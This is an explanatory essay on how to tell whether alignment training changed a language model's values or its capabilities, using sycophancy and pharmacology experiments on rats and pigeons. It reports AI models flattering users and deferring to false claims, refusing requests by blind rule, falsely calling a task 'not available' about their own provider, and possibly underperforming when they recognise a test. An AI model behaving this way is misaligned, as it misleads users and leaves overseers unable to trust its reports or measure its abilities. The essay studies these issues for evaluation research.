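# Separating value shifts from capability shifts after alignment training

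## Why one change in behaviour can have two causes

Alignment training is further training that developers use to make a language model behave as they intend, for instance to follow instructions, refuse to help with crimes, or stop praising bad work. If a behaviour becomes rarer after this training, the cause may be a value shift, in which the model weighs outcomes differently, or a capability shift, in which it becomes less able to produce the behaviour. Both can happen together, and counting the behaviour before and after training may give the same result in all three cases.

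Behavioural pharmacologists faced this problem long before language models existed. A drug can make a rat stop working for food because the rat no longer values the food or because it can no longer do the work. Their experiments to tell these causes apart are the main source of methods for doing the same with a model.

### Training after pretraining

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous, mostly unsorted collection. This base model can continue a document but does not reliably act as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual order as supervised fine-tuning followed by preference alignment, with extra stages in some recipes.

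Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict text, but on a curated set of prompts with example answers. The model becomes more likely to give similar answers, and it picks up their format, tone and habits.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments as a score. The language model then generates answers, and developers adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

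Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen earlier copy of the model as a reference.

The "preference" in these names refers to the preferences of the people (or AI judges) who compared the answers. Neither procedure guarantees that the model ends up with a matching preference. Training changes the model's weights in whatever way makes the preferred answers more likely, and it can also do this by damaging the model's ability to write the rejected kind of answer.

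### A model that flatters less

Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a model does this in 40% of test conversations, for example by praising a weak essay or agreeing with a mistaken claim because the user seems attached to it. The developer trains it on comparisons in which the judges favoured the candid answer, and the rate falls to 13%. These figures are invented, but a starting rate of 40% is plausible. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which models from seven families agreed with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time, on average, when it was stated simply as "I believe the answer is X".

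The developer hopes that the model now prefers accuracy, so that it can still tell what the user wants to hear, and could still write it, but gives the honest answer instead. The model may instead have become worse at working out what the user wants to hear. To flatter, it has to infer what the user believes or hopes, often from a passing phrase, and then find a reply that will please. If it no longer notices that an essay is the user's own work, it will review the essay as it would a stranger's, and a grader will mark the review as candid.

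The cause of the change affects how the model is likely to behave later. A model that has come to put accuracy first should also do so in situations the training never covered, such as when a user asks about a business plan or a worrying symptom. A model that has lost the skill of reading users may be worse at useful tasks that need it, such as guessing what a student wrongly believes or what the reader of a condolence letter can bear. Later training on customer-service conversations, for example, might restore the skill and the flattery with it, since the model's inclination to flatter never changed. These predictions are reasoned from the two definitions, and a value learned in a narrow setting could well fail to carry over to other settings.

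The worry about useful tasks has better evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a claim to factual multiple-choice questions and varied who made it. On half of the questions in their main comparison, the model had started with a wrong answer and the claim was correct, so adopting it would help. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look far less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source the prompt presented as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Much of Opus 5's apparent independence from users is therefore a general tendency to keep its original answer, whoever suggests a different one.

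Two models differ in many ways, so Shapira and colleagues also altered single models, using instructions against sycophancy and, for the open-weight models, steering (adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity). The user's influence and the trustworthy source's influence fell together, with a correlation between the two drops of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones. They then set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small open models, about one weight in ten million. They chose weights that contributed to sycophantic answers and spared those that mattered most for ordinary ones. Sycophancy fell, and scores on reading, factual knowledge and coding barely changed. But the models also accepted fewer correct corrections from credible sources, which a developer who checked only the flattery rate and the standard benchmarks would have missed. None of these interventions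 was a training run, so they are a reason for caution in interpreting the fall from 40% to 13%, but they don't show what caused it.

Another result from the same experiments complicates both readings. The models deferred to a user's false claim about equally whether the prompt said that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. So, at least on factual questions, a model may defer without trying to please the user. If so, there is no attempt to please that training could discourage or disable.

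The flattery rate itself is a mixture. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two quantities in multiple-choice tests where the user suggests a wrong answer:

- gap = log p(the model's own answer) − log p(the suggested answer), measured before any suggestion
- push = the amount by which the suggestion reduces that gap

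The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push from the user's suggestion is at least as large as the gap between the model's preferred answer and the suggested one. With two options, a gap of 1 and a push of 1.5 produce a switch. If the gap grows to 4 and the push stays the same, the model keeps its answer. Something similar happens in practice. Across 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training) in five lineages, Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the model's lead for its preferred answer by roughly two to twenty, while accuracy on three of the four datasets moved by only a few points. Post-trained models therefore switched less often than their base models when the suggestion was in the question, even though the push was no smaller. Larger leads protect wrong answers just as much as right ones. This firmness is therefore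 not a new regard for accuracy, but it is unclear whether it counts as a change in values or in capability.

Real training runs also give less tidy results than the invented one. Yang and colleagues tested three open models at each stage of training. When users objected to correct answers from one of them, Tülu 3, it abandoned those answers 50.9% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 45.1% after direct preference optimisation. Over the same stage, its agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. Neither a general shift towards accuracy nor a general loss of skill at reading users would easily explain both changes.

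We can't infer the change from the type of training either. Many researchers blame preference alignment for sycophancy, but in comparisons by Yang and colleagues, the fine-tuned checkpoints already had at least 92% of the preference-aligned model's sycophancy score, and the preference stage raised the score in only four of nine cases. Human preference data is mixed too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The widest margins were often where agreement was appropriate.

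### Rats, levers and pimozide

In a typical experiment on drugs and motivation, experimenters put a hungry rat in a small chamber with a food tray and a lever that can deliver a pellet when pressed. The pellet is a reinforcer, an outcome that maintains the behaviour that produces it. The schedule is the rule that determines which presses produce a pellet and when. Under continuous reinforcement, every press produces a pellet. Under a random-interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after an unpredictable wait, and the next press delivers it. A schedule for low rates delivers a pellet only if the rat has waited long enough since its last press. When the experimenters stop the pellets, the rat gradually stops pressing. Psychologists use "extinction" for both the procedure and the decline in pressing.

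Pimozide is an antipsychotic drug that blocks the receptors for dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to signal to each other. Rats on pimozide press levers for food less often. By the 1970s there were two explanations. Dopamine might carry the rewarding effect of food, so that blocking it made the food less rewarding. Or the drug might make it harder for the rats to move, since drugs that block dopamine also make animals move less in general. A rat that has trouble moving will press less however much it values the food.

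Roy Wise and three colleagues published the best-known argument for the reward explanation in *Science* in 1978. According to Wise's account in *Dopamine and Reward* (2008), they gave pimozide to well-trained rats on four test days, with drug-free retraining in between. On the first test day the rats pressed as much as usual, or nearly as much at the higher dose. On later test days they still began at a normal rate but stopped earlier and earlier. A comparison group got no drug and no food on its test days, and its presses fell from the normal 200 to 100, 50 and 25. The drugged rats' presses fell in a similar way, even though they still received pellets.

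Wise and his colleagues used another group to test whether the decline came from the drug building up in the body. These rats had their first three injections in the home cage, without a lever, and got access to the lever only after the fourth. They pressed as eagerly as rats on their first dose. So the decline depended on having eaten the food while on the drug, and the researchers concluded that the rats had found the food disappointing. They argued that a rat with a movement problem should press badly from the first minute.

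Mason, Beninger and colleagues (1980) soon challenged this account in *Pimozide-Induced Suppression of Responding*. They reproduced the decline, then considered what else should happen if pimozide worked by removing the reward. Giving the drug and withholding food together should reduce pressing no more than either does alone. Experience of one condition should also carry over to the other, so a rat given pimozide on the fourth day, after three days of extinction, should press even less.

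Neither prediction held. Rats given the drug and no food stopped pressing sooner than rats under only one of those conditions. Rats switched from extinction to pimozide with food pressed more on the fourth day, and so did rats switched the other way. On a schedule that rewarded only presses at least 15 seconds apart, extinction reduced pressing but pimozide did not. Mason and colleagues concluded that the drug does not block food reward. They left open what it does instead, suggesting that it either makes responses harder to start or has some unpleasant effect that builds up as the animal keeps responding.

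These results are strong evidence against the idea that pimozide abolishes reward and does nothing else, but weaker evidence against the idea that it merely dulls reward. In the extinction sessions, the feeder still clicked at each press, and a click that rats have long associated with food can keep them pressing for a while. If pimozide dulled the rewarding effect of both the food and the click, removing the food would still change the rats' behaviour further. The failure to carry over is also inconclusive, since a rat might learn about the lever separately when drugged and when sober.

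The two camps disagreed about one of the experiments. Rats that find no food at the end of a runway on some training days keep running longer once the food stops for good than rats that found it every day. Mason and colleagues gave rats pimozide on half of the training days instead of withholding food, and saw no such persistence. Wise cites later runway studies by Ettenberg and Camp in which giving haloperidol, another dopamine blocker, on some training days produced the same persistence as withholding food.

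Richard Beninger, who co-wrote the 1980 critique, reviewed the question in *Dissociating the Effects of Altered Dopaminergic Function on Performance and Learning* (Beninger, 1989). He concludes that dopamine is involved both in movement and in learning from reward. He bases this on other kinds of experiment that used control procedures, and similar procedures could be used with models. He writes that the lever-pressing data alone would have left the issue unresolved. An overall fall in pressing fits either explanation, and even the gradual decline could be the result of the rat learning to avoid an unpleasant effort.

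### Designs for telling the two apart

The developer with the 13% figure is roughly where the pimozide researchers were when all they had was a lower count of presses. Several designs go further:

- Rate-dependency analysis compares a treatment's effects on behaviours that were common and rare to begin with, because a drug's effect often varies with the starting rate.
- Response curves plot the amount of behaviour against the size or frequency of the reward. A loss of reward value and a loss of response capacity should change the curve in different ways.
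- Progressive-ratio tests raise the price of each reward, in presses, until the animal stops paying.
- Control tasks need the same abilities as the target behaviour but do not engage the value under test. In the rat studies that *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* reviews, dopamine blockers cut lever pressing while the animals ate at least as much of the free chow beside them. For a model, control copies with no training or with irrelevant training do a related job.
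- Tests of unused ability give the subject every reason to produce the missing behaviour and check whether it returns.
- Choice tests after the treatment is over let the animal learn on the drug and choose without it, so that clumsiness during the choice cannot explain the result.

A language model may also flatter less simply because it recognises that it is being tested, a complication the pimozide researchers did not have to consider.

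## What counts as a value and what counts as a capability

A model's values are the weights it gives to different outcomes, and its choices show them when its abilities are intact. Its capabilities are what it can reliably do when the situation gives it every reason to.

The definitions of value and capability depend on each other. An observer must know that a model could have chosen differently to infer its values from its choices, and that it had a reason to perform to infer its abilities from its performance. Philosophers have studied what it means for a person to be able to do something since the eighteenth century, and most of their theories start from the idea of trying.

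### Ability as success when one tries

A person sitting in silence may still be able to speak French, so having an ability is different from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out the most prominent account, the conditional analysis, which holds that someone has the ability to do A if and only if they would do A if they tried. On this account, a failure to do A counts against the ability only if the person tried.

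The encyclopedia entry also separates general from specific ability. A trained tennis player with no racquet or court nearby has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve right now. Similarly, if a developer adds a filter that blocks every insulting reply, the model keeps its general ability to write insults, although the model and filter together can't deliver one. A capability shift is a change in general ability, so adding the filter doesn't count as one.

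On a rival account, people are able to do whatever is possible given their nature and circumstances. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, considers Susie, a small child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. It is possible that she will hit it on her next throw, but few people would readily agree that she can. The problem is worse for language models, because a program that picks words at random could produce any text with enough luck, so on this account it would have almost every ability.

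Machine-learning researchers usually exclude luck by requiring reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability when the probability of success is above a threshold. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar test items, because a single failure can come from ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the answer. Neither definition depends on whether the model tries, so a model that always declines a task scores the same as one that can't do it, and we need to tell these two cases apart.

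### What "trying" means for a language model

Philosophers have adapted the conditional analysis to language models. In their version, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across many test questions when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of picking each next word. Evaluators may vary these conditions because doing so can improve a model's answers without changing its weights, as adding a few worked examples to the prompt often does.

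Being "directed at the task" replaces trying and requires no conscious intention. An experimenter can check for it by changing the question. The output should change if the difference matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question also gives the right answer, but it will still output 57 after the numbers change, so its answer is no evidence that it can add.

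The same check works for flattery. The experimenter keeps the essay the same and changes what the user hopes to hear. If the model is attempting flattery, its reply should turn critical when the user wants permission to abandon the essay, but stay favourable when only the user's greeting changes. A model that praises every essay regardless of what the user wants is not attempting flattery in this sense.

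To measure capability, an evaluator discards the outputs that are not attempts and calculates how often the rest succeed. If accidental successes are rare enough to ignore, then:

flattery rate = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose the original model attempted flattery in 50% of conversations and succeeded in 80% of its attempts, which gives the 40% rate in the running example. The rate would fall to 13% if attempts dropped to 16.25% of conversations and the success rate stayed at 80%, or if attempts stayed at 50% and the success rate dropped to 26%. Only the drop in success rate is a loss of capability by this definition.

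The philosophers who proposed this analysis argue that preference training mostly makes a model attempt a behaviour less often. They reason that it changes the weights little compared with pretraining, that common methods penalise large departures from the original model, and that a little further training easily undoes it and clever prompts get around it. The argument works well for their main example, hate speech, since a model that has stopped writing insults can usually still write them. It is weaker for flattery, which depends on a more delicate skill. When Shapira and colleagues suppressed sycophancy by other means, the models also became less willing to accept good corrections.

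The analysis is also limited when a model rarely attempts a task, because there are few attempts to count and they may come from unusually easy or strongly worded cases. The success rate among them may then be a poor estimate of how well the model would have done in the conversations where it made no attempt.

### Objections to the conditional analysis

The simple conditional analysis has well-known counterexamples. In one of Mandelkern's, Susie is in a lift whose wires are crossed, so the second-floor button takes her to the third floor and the third-floor button takes her to the second. She can get to the second floor, but she will fail if she tries. In another, a man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tries to, he will think about his breathing and breathe abnormally.

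A more serious objection for trained models concerns people who cannot try. Sam's phobia of red sweets is so strong that he can't even begin to reach for one. Perhaps he would succeed if he tried, but it seems wrong to say that he can take one. Similarly, training could be so thorough that no prompt ever gets a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, or that claim might have no clear truth value, but many people would say that the training had removed the ability.

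Mandelkern favours a repair that he and colleagues developed in 2017. On this view, someone can do A if they would do A by trying some available action, which need not be A itself. Susie can reach the second floor because she can try to go to the third. For a language model, one could count an action as available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. A model with almost no chance of starting a hateful sentence would then lack the ability to write one, even if its weights still contain all the relevant knowledge. Critics doubt that the repair handles cases where people cannot try. Other philosophers identify an ability with a disposition to succeed when trying, but *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that this view has some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

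The repair also makes ability depend on how finely we describe the available actions. In another case Mandelkern discusses, Jim faces ten buttons and doesn't know which one turns on the autopilot. If the available action is "try to turn on the autopilot", there is a one in ten chance that he can do it. If the actions are "press button one", "press button two" and so on, he certainly can, because one of them works. A model that can no longer recognise what users want to hear is in Jim's position. It can write the reply that would please the user, but it can't tell which reply that is. For alignment training, it is more useful to ask whether the model can flatter this user given what it can work out from the conversation, and by that standard it has lost a capability.

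Mandelkern argues that someone who tries to hit the bullseye and does so by a fluke was able to hit it on that throw. Others reply that ability requires control. This dispute is about specific ability. Both sides can agree that one lucky throw doesn't show a general ability, so the dispute matters little for comparing a model before and after training.

### Values, beliefs, effort, habits and rules

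Saying what counts as a value takes a little decision theory. In a standard model of choice, an agent scores each action *a* by adding up its possible outcomes *o*, with a deduction for effort:

score(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*) − c(*a*)

Here the agent's values are u, the weights on each outcome. P is the agent's belief about how likely the outcome is, and c is the penalty for the effort. A language model may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to these terms, but the formula shows how different changes can produce the same choice.

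Suppose a candid review scores 1 and a pleased user is worth 2. The model estimates that praise has an 80% chance of pleasing the user, and praise costs no effort. Praise then scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the model flatters. Any one of these changes would reduce the score to 0.8 and make the model candid:

- The worth of a pleased user falls from 2 to 1. This is a value shift.
- The estimated chance that praise will please falls from 80% to 40%. This is a change of belief.
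- Praise acquires an effort cost of 0.8, perhaps because training has made the model favour short replies and convincing praise takes several paragraphs. This is a change in effort.

Habits and refusal rules work differently, because a cue triggers the response without any weighing of outcomes. A model with a habit of opening reviews with a criticism will do so even when criticism serves no purpose. A model with a refusal rule declines any request with a certain feature, such as a mention of explosives. The developer may have had good reasons for the rule, but the model can follow it without giving them any weight. To tell a rule from a value, an experimenter can keep the feature and change what is at stake. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around a rule whether it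 is just, unjust or absurd. This behavior looks much more like a refusal rule than a judgment about consequences.

### Three hard cases

#### A model that says "I can't"

People often say "I can't" about things they are able to do. A man with dinner plans, for example, may say it to turn down a film. Models do this too. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) separate refusals of things a model cannot do from refusals of things it should not do, and note that models learn to refuse during post-training. We should therefore expect models to say "I can't" more often after alignment training, even if their capabilities have not changed.

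Li and colleagues sort refusals by the reason given: none, lack of capacity, company policy or ethics. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, which complied fully or partly 21% of the time. Most of the models gave ethical reasons for refusing. The researchers judged compliance by the content of each reply, because some replies open with a refusal and then answer the request, while others open by agreeing and never answer it. Since these opening statements can be wrong about whether the model complies, we shouldn't put much trust in the reasons it gives for refusing either.

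Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes a model that readily evaluated outside companies and fictional organisations. When asked about its own provider or its internal policies, it replied that the function was "not available" or that it needed internal documents. Lee calls this learned incapacity. By the conditional analysis, the model probably still has the general ability, since it does similar work elsewhere, so the refusal is not evidence of a capability shift. The refusal could come from a rule or a value, and we can't determine which from the transcript. The evidence is also limited to a single conversation of 86 turns, and the model may have had less information to use when discussing its provider.

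#### A model that no longer notices an opportunity

The check for trying gives a misleading result for a model that no longer notices that the user wrote the essay. Its reply doesn't change with what the user hopes to hear, so an evaluator would record no attempt to flatter and might conclude that the model's values had changed.

A better test is to ask the model directly what the user hopes to hear. If it can't tell, it has lost a capability. If it answers correctly and then flatters the user once that hope is explicit, it can still infer what the user wants and is still inclined to flatter, but it no longer habitually looks for hints. If it answers correctly and still gives a candid review, a value shift becomes more likely, though a rule against praise would produce the same reply.

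#### A model that has forgotten a fact

Grapefruit juice interacts dangerously with some cholesterol drugs. Suppose a model used to warn patients about this but recommends the juice after training. It may care less about patients' health, or it may have lost the fact. An experimenter can put the fact in the prompt and ask again. If the warning returns, the model still cares about the patient but had lost the fact. This is a capability shift because the model can't recall the fact even when a lot depends on it. A model that has acquired a false belief needs the same test, but it may reject the correction, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart.

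### Why behaviour alone doesn't settle it

All these cases needed an extra test because the original behaviour fitted several explanations. One can turn this into a general argument:

1. An observer sees only the model's behaviour, meaning what it does in each situation.
2. Behaviour is the joint product of the model's values and the process that turns them into action. That process includes perception, memory, belief, planning and skill.
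3. Many different pairs of values and process produce the same behaviour.
4. So behaviour alone determines neither the values nor the process.

Lee's paper contains a small example of the third premise. It describes the tendency to refuse as σ(β(A − C)), where A is the pressure from alignment training, C is the model's competence, β sets how sharply the tendency responds, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because only the difference between A and C matters, raising A by one increases refusals exactly as much as lowering C by one, so we cannot tell from a refusal rate which has happened.

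Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were concerned with AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, which is difficult because people make systematic mistakes. They model an agent as having a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The policy π specifies the agent's action in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

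"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) first proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward function. So an observer who knows everything the agent would ever do, but assumes nothing about its planner, can't rule out any reward function.

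Take a model with two possible replies to a weak essay, praise and a candid review. After training it always gives the candid review. At least four explanations fit:

| What the model values more | How it turns values into replies | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | Picks the reply it values most | Candid |
| Praise | Picks the reply it values least | Candid |
| Neither | Gives a candid review regardless | Candid |
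| Praise | Can write only candid reviews | Candid |

The theorem applies to the lost capability that worries the developer, where a model values praise but can write only candid reviews. That model's planner gives the same output for every reward function, like the planner in the proof. The theorem is therefore relevant even though it also allows cases that seem absurd, such as a model that picks what it values least.

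The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce a given policy at all, some reward function makes it do so. After training, we can always explain a model's new behaviour by keeping its old values and changing the planner, but we can explain it by changing only the values only if the old planner could have produced that behaviour under some reward function. So if a model starts to do something that it could not have done before training under any incentive, a change in values alone cannot explain it.

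Each premise of the argument can be challenged. Researchers can see more than a model's behaviour because they can look inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand who has to call or fold. She calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but examining her algorithm would show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if we know what the parts of the algorithm represent, which is hard to establish for both brains and neural networks.

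The second premise assumes that values exist separately from the process. In people, and perhaps in models, there may be no clean division between the two, and where to draw the line may depend on what one wants to use the distinction for. That would make the inference even harder.

### Why simpler explanations don't rescue the inference

When many theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this preference does not exclude the absurd pairs, because those pairs are among the simplest. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

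Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. But adding a few instructions to that program turns it into an absurd pair. In one such pair, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner runs the program. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the program would do, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

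Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair of planner and reward function, (p, R), from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs again before it acts, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer or shorter, but the model now has the opposite values. Measures of simplicity that also count computing time have the same problem.

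Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to record, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step in their argument. Critics point out that the sensible pair could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. They add that the same reasoning would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe, since they could always start from an empty universe and write all of history into the laws.

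The criticism of the conjecture is fair, but it has less force against the sign-reversed pair. The choice of programming language can change which of two opposite pairs is shorter, and a developer would not want that choice to decide what a model values.

### What further measurements can add

People often agree about each other's motives. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them. A common one is that the agent makes random errors but takes better actions more often. This is too strict for people, whose mistakes are often systematic, so some researchers start with this assumption and then adjust their model of how the agent plans to fit the data.

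*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes attributing preferences to people in order to predict them from doing so in order to satisfy them. A developer's task is easier in one respect, because the developer mainly wants to predict what the model will do next. If two pairs of values and capabilities imply the same behavior in every possible situation, choosing between them doesn't affect that prediction. But a lost skill and a changed value can imply the same behavior in the situations tested so far and different behavior in later ones. Further tests can help tell them apart.

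We can respond to the identifiability argument by measuring ability separately and varying the incentives. Suppose the developer tells the trained model that its only aim is to please the user, and the model now attempts flattery in almost every conversation. The flattery rate then approximates its success rate per attempt. If it rises to 80%, the skill is intact, and dividing the ordinary flattery rate of 13% by 80% gives the ordinary rate of attempts, 16.25%. If it rises only to 26%, the model has probably lost skill, but this is weaker evidence than a high rate would be, because the instruction may not have been strong enough to make the model attempt flattery in most conversations.

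These inferences need assumptions that the behaviour itself can't provide:

- The incentive must appeal to the model, so that offering more of it makes the rewarded reply more likely. This excludes the model that picks what it values least. Data alone can't exclude it, because one could always reinterpret the incentive as a penalty.
- The ability test must use the same skill as the target behaviour. Otherwise a model might read people well in a quiz about fictional characters and badly in a real conversation.
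- Changing the incentive must leave the ability alone. An instruction that mentions what the user hopes to hear has already done part of the work.
- Measuring the ability must leave the values alone. A long series of examples in the prompt, for instance, might change what the model favours in the rest of the conversation.
- The model must do its best on the ability test.

Some of these assumptions can be checked. An experimenter can compare several ability tests, or look for evidence that the test and the target behaviour use the same internal components. It is harder to check that the model is performing at its full ability. A model that recognises an ability test, or is playing the part of a less able assistant, may score below its real level, which would look like a capability shift.

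## Rate-dependency and the starting level of a behaviour

To tell whether training affected one behaviour more than another, a developer needs to know how common each was beforehand. Behavioural pharmacologists encountered this problem in the 1950s, when they found that the same dose of a drug could sharply reduce an action under one schedule of reward and leave it unchanged under another.

### Pigeons on pentobarbital

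Peter Dews described the founding experiment in *Studies on behavior. I. Differential sensitivity to pentobarbital of pecking performance* (1955). He trained pigeons to peck for food under two schedules. On a fixed-ratio schedule, every 50th peck earned food, and the birds pecked quickly and steadily. On a fixed-interval schedule, the first peck made after 15 minutes had passed earned food. These birds pecked slowly on average, speeding up as the interval went on. Dews then gave the pigeons pentobarbital, a sedative. Doses that markedly reduced pecking on the interval schedule did not reduce it on the ratio schedule.

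A dose that left pigeons unable to peck, or that removed all their interest in food, would have stopped the pecking on both schedules. A partial loss of interest is harder to exclude. The interval schedule also delivered food much less often, and a bird that is slightly less interested in food might stop pecking on that schedule first.

Later experiments with amphetamine, a stimulant, suggested that a drug's effect on a behaviour generally varies with how often the behaviour occurred before the drug. Pharmacologists called this rate-dependency. At moderate doses, amphetamine tended to raise low rates of responding and lower high ones. The direction of the effect depends on the drug, since pentobarbital reduced the slow pecking most.

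### Plotting the effect against the starting rate

The standard test for rate-dependency is a regression, which fits a straight line to a set of points. Each point is a behaviour with its own control rate, meaning its rate without the drug:

log(drug rate ÷ control rate) = a + b × log(control rate)

The left-hand side is zero if the drug changes nothing, positive if it raises the rate and negative if it lowers it. Suppose that a is 1 and b is −0.5, using logarithms to base 10 and rates in pecks per minute. The line then predicts:

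| Control rate | Drug rate | Drug rate ÷ control rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 25 | 50 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 225 | 150 | 0.67 |

The slope, b, measures how much the proportional effect depends on the starting rate. If b is 0, the drug multiplies every rate by the same number. If b is −1, every behaviour ends up at the same rate, whatever its starting rate. A slope between 0 and −1, as in the table, means the drug narrows the differences between rates without removing them.

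The intercept, a, is the predicted effect on a behaviour with a control rate of one response per minute, here a tenfold increase. It mostly describes the effect on rare behaviours, and it changes if the experimenter counts responses per hour instead. The line also has a crossing point, here a control rate of 100 pecks per minute, where the drug has no effect.

In a 1981 experiment with d-amphetamine, the more potent form of amphetamine, data from four rats gave lines like this. The lines sloped downwards, more steeply at the higher of two doses, according to the abstract on Behaviorist Book Club, a training site for behaviour analysts.

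### Response rate or frequency of reward

Animals usually respond faster when food comes more often, so the control rate might only be a proxy for how often food comes. In 1975 two experimenters tried to separate the two, using schedules that rewarded only suitably spaced responses. Their pigeons responded at a different rate in each of three parts of a session, although food came equally often in all three. Their rats got food most often where they responded most slowly, the reverse of the usual relationship.

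Small doses of d-amphetamine still raised low response rates proportionately more than moderate ones, and moderate rates more than high ones. Larger doses lowered all three, high rates the most. The experimenters concluded that the effect depended mainly on response rate. *Rate-dependent effects of amphetamine on responding under random-interval schedules of reinforcement* describes a similar attempt with 12 schedules, which varied response rate independently of food frequency at only one food frequency. Response rate and food frequency both correlated with the drug's effect, and response rate was the better predictor.

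Brain stimulation gives an experimenter finer control over the starting rate. For *Use of intracranial self-stimulation to evaluate abuse-related and abuse-limiting effects* (2013), Bauer, Banks and colleagues implanted electrodes in 38 rats and let them press a lever for half-second bursts of stimulation. Over ten one-minute trials, the experimenters lowered the frequency of the pulses from 158 to 56 per second, and the rats pressed less and less. The experimenters then tested 11 drugs that make nerve cells release dopamine, serotonin or both. The drugs most selective for dopamine only raised pressing, and fenfluramine, which releases serotonin, only lowered it. Drugs that released a lot of both raised low rates and lowered high ones.

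When researchers applied the rate-dependency regression to this set of drugs, every drug had a rate-dependent effect at some dose. Each drug's highest intercept across doses correlated with how selectively the drug releases dopamine (R² = 0.50) and with the breakpoint in monkeys, which is the largest amount of work an animal will do for one dose (R² = 0.64). The intercept may therefore be related to how rewarding a drug is.

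The slope is harder to interpret. Bauer and colleagues mixed a dopamine-releasing drug with fenfluramine and reproduced the same pattern, in which low response rates rise and high ones fall. One drug raises pressing and the other lowers it, so a single sloping line can be the sum of two different actions. This method also sets the response rate by changing the strength of the reward, so it can't separate rate from reward strength as the 1975 experiment did. The full curve of pressing against pulse frequency can help separate reward from capacity, but the regression discards the curve's shape.

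### A pattern without an explanation

In a 1984 essay, the behavioural pharmacologist Marc Branch argued that rate-dependency was less general than its supporters had hoped, and that it described a pattern without explaining it. For example, knowing that a pigeon pecked slowly before the drug doesn't explain why it pecked slowly or what the drug changed.

One experiment found the opposite of the usual pattern. According to the abstract, reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club, four pigeons pecked quickly in one part of a session and slowly in another, for about the same amount of food. In the slow part, two pigeons had a signal that showed when food was available, and the other two got food whether they pecked or not. Small doses of d-amphetamine increased the fast pecking, but no dose increased the slow pecking. This is probably because most pecks in the slow part did nothing to produce food,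 whereas a bird on an ordinary interval schedule pecks slowly even though any peck might produce food. If so, the drug's effect depended on why the rate was low as well as on how low it was.

Thirty years after Branch's essay, Pitts (2014) wrote in *Reconsidering the concept of behavioral mechanisms of drug action* that the relation between behaviour and its consequences can clearly determine what a drug does, but that behavioural pharmacologists still lacked a coherent framework for describing how.

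### The baseline on both sides of the equation

The regression is also statistically flawed because the control rate appears on both sides, once on its own and once as the denominator of the ratio. If a pigeon happens to be slow on the day the experimenter measures its control rate, its starting rate looks too low and its response to the drug looks too large. A fast day has the reverse effect. Enough of these errors will produce a downward slope even if the pigeons receive only salt water.

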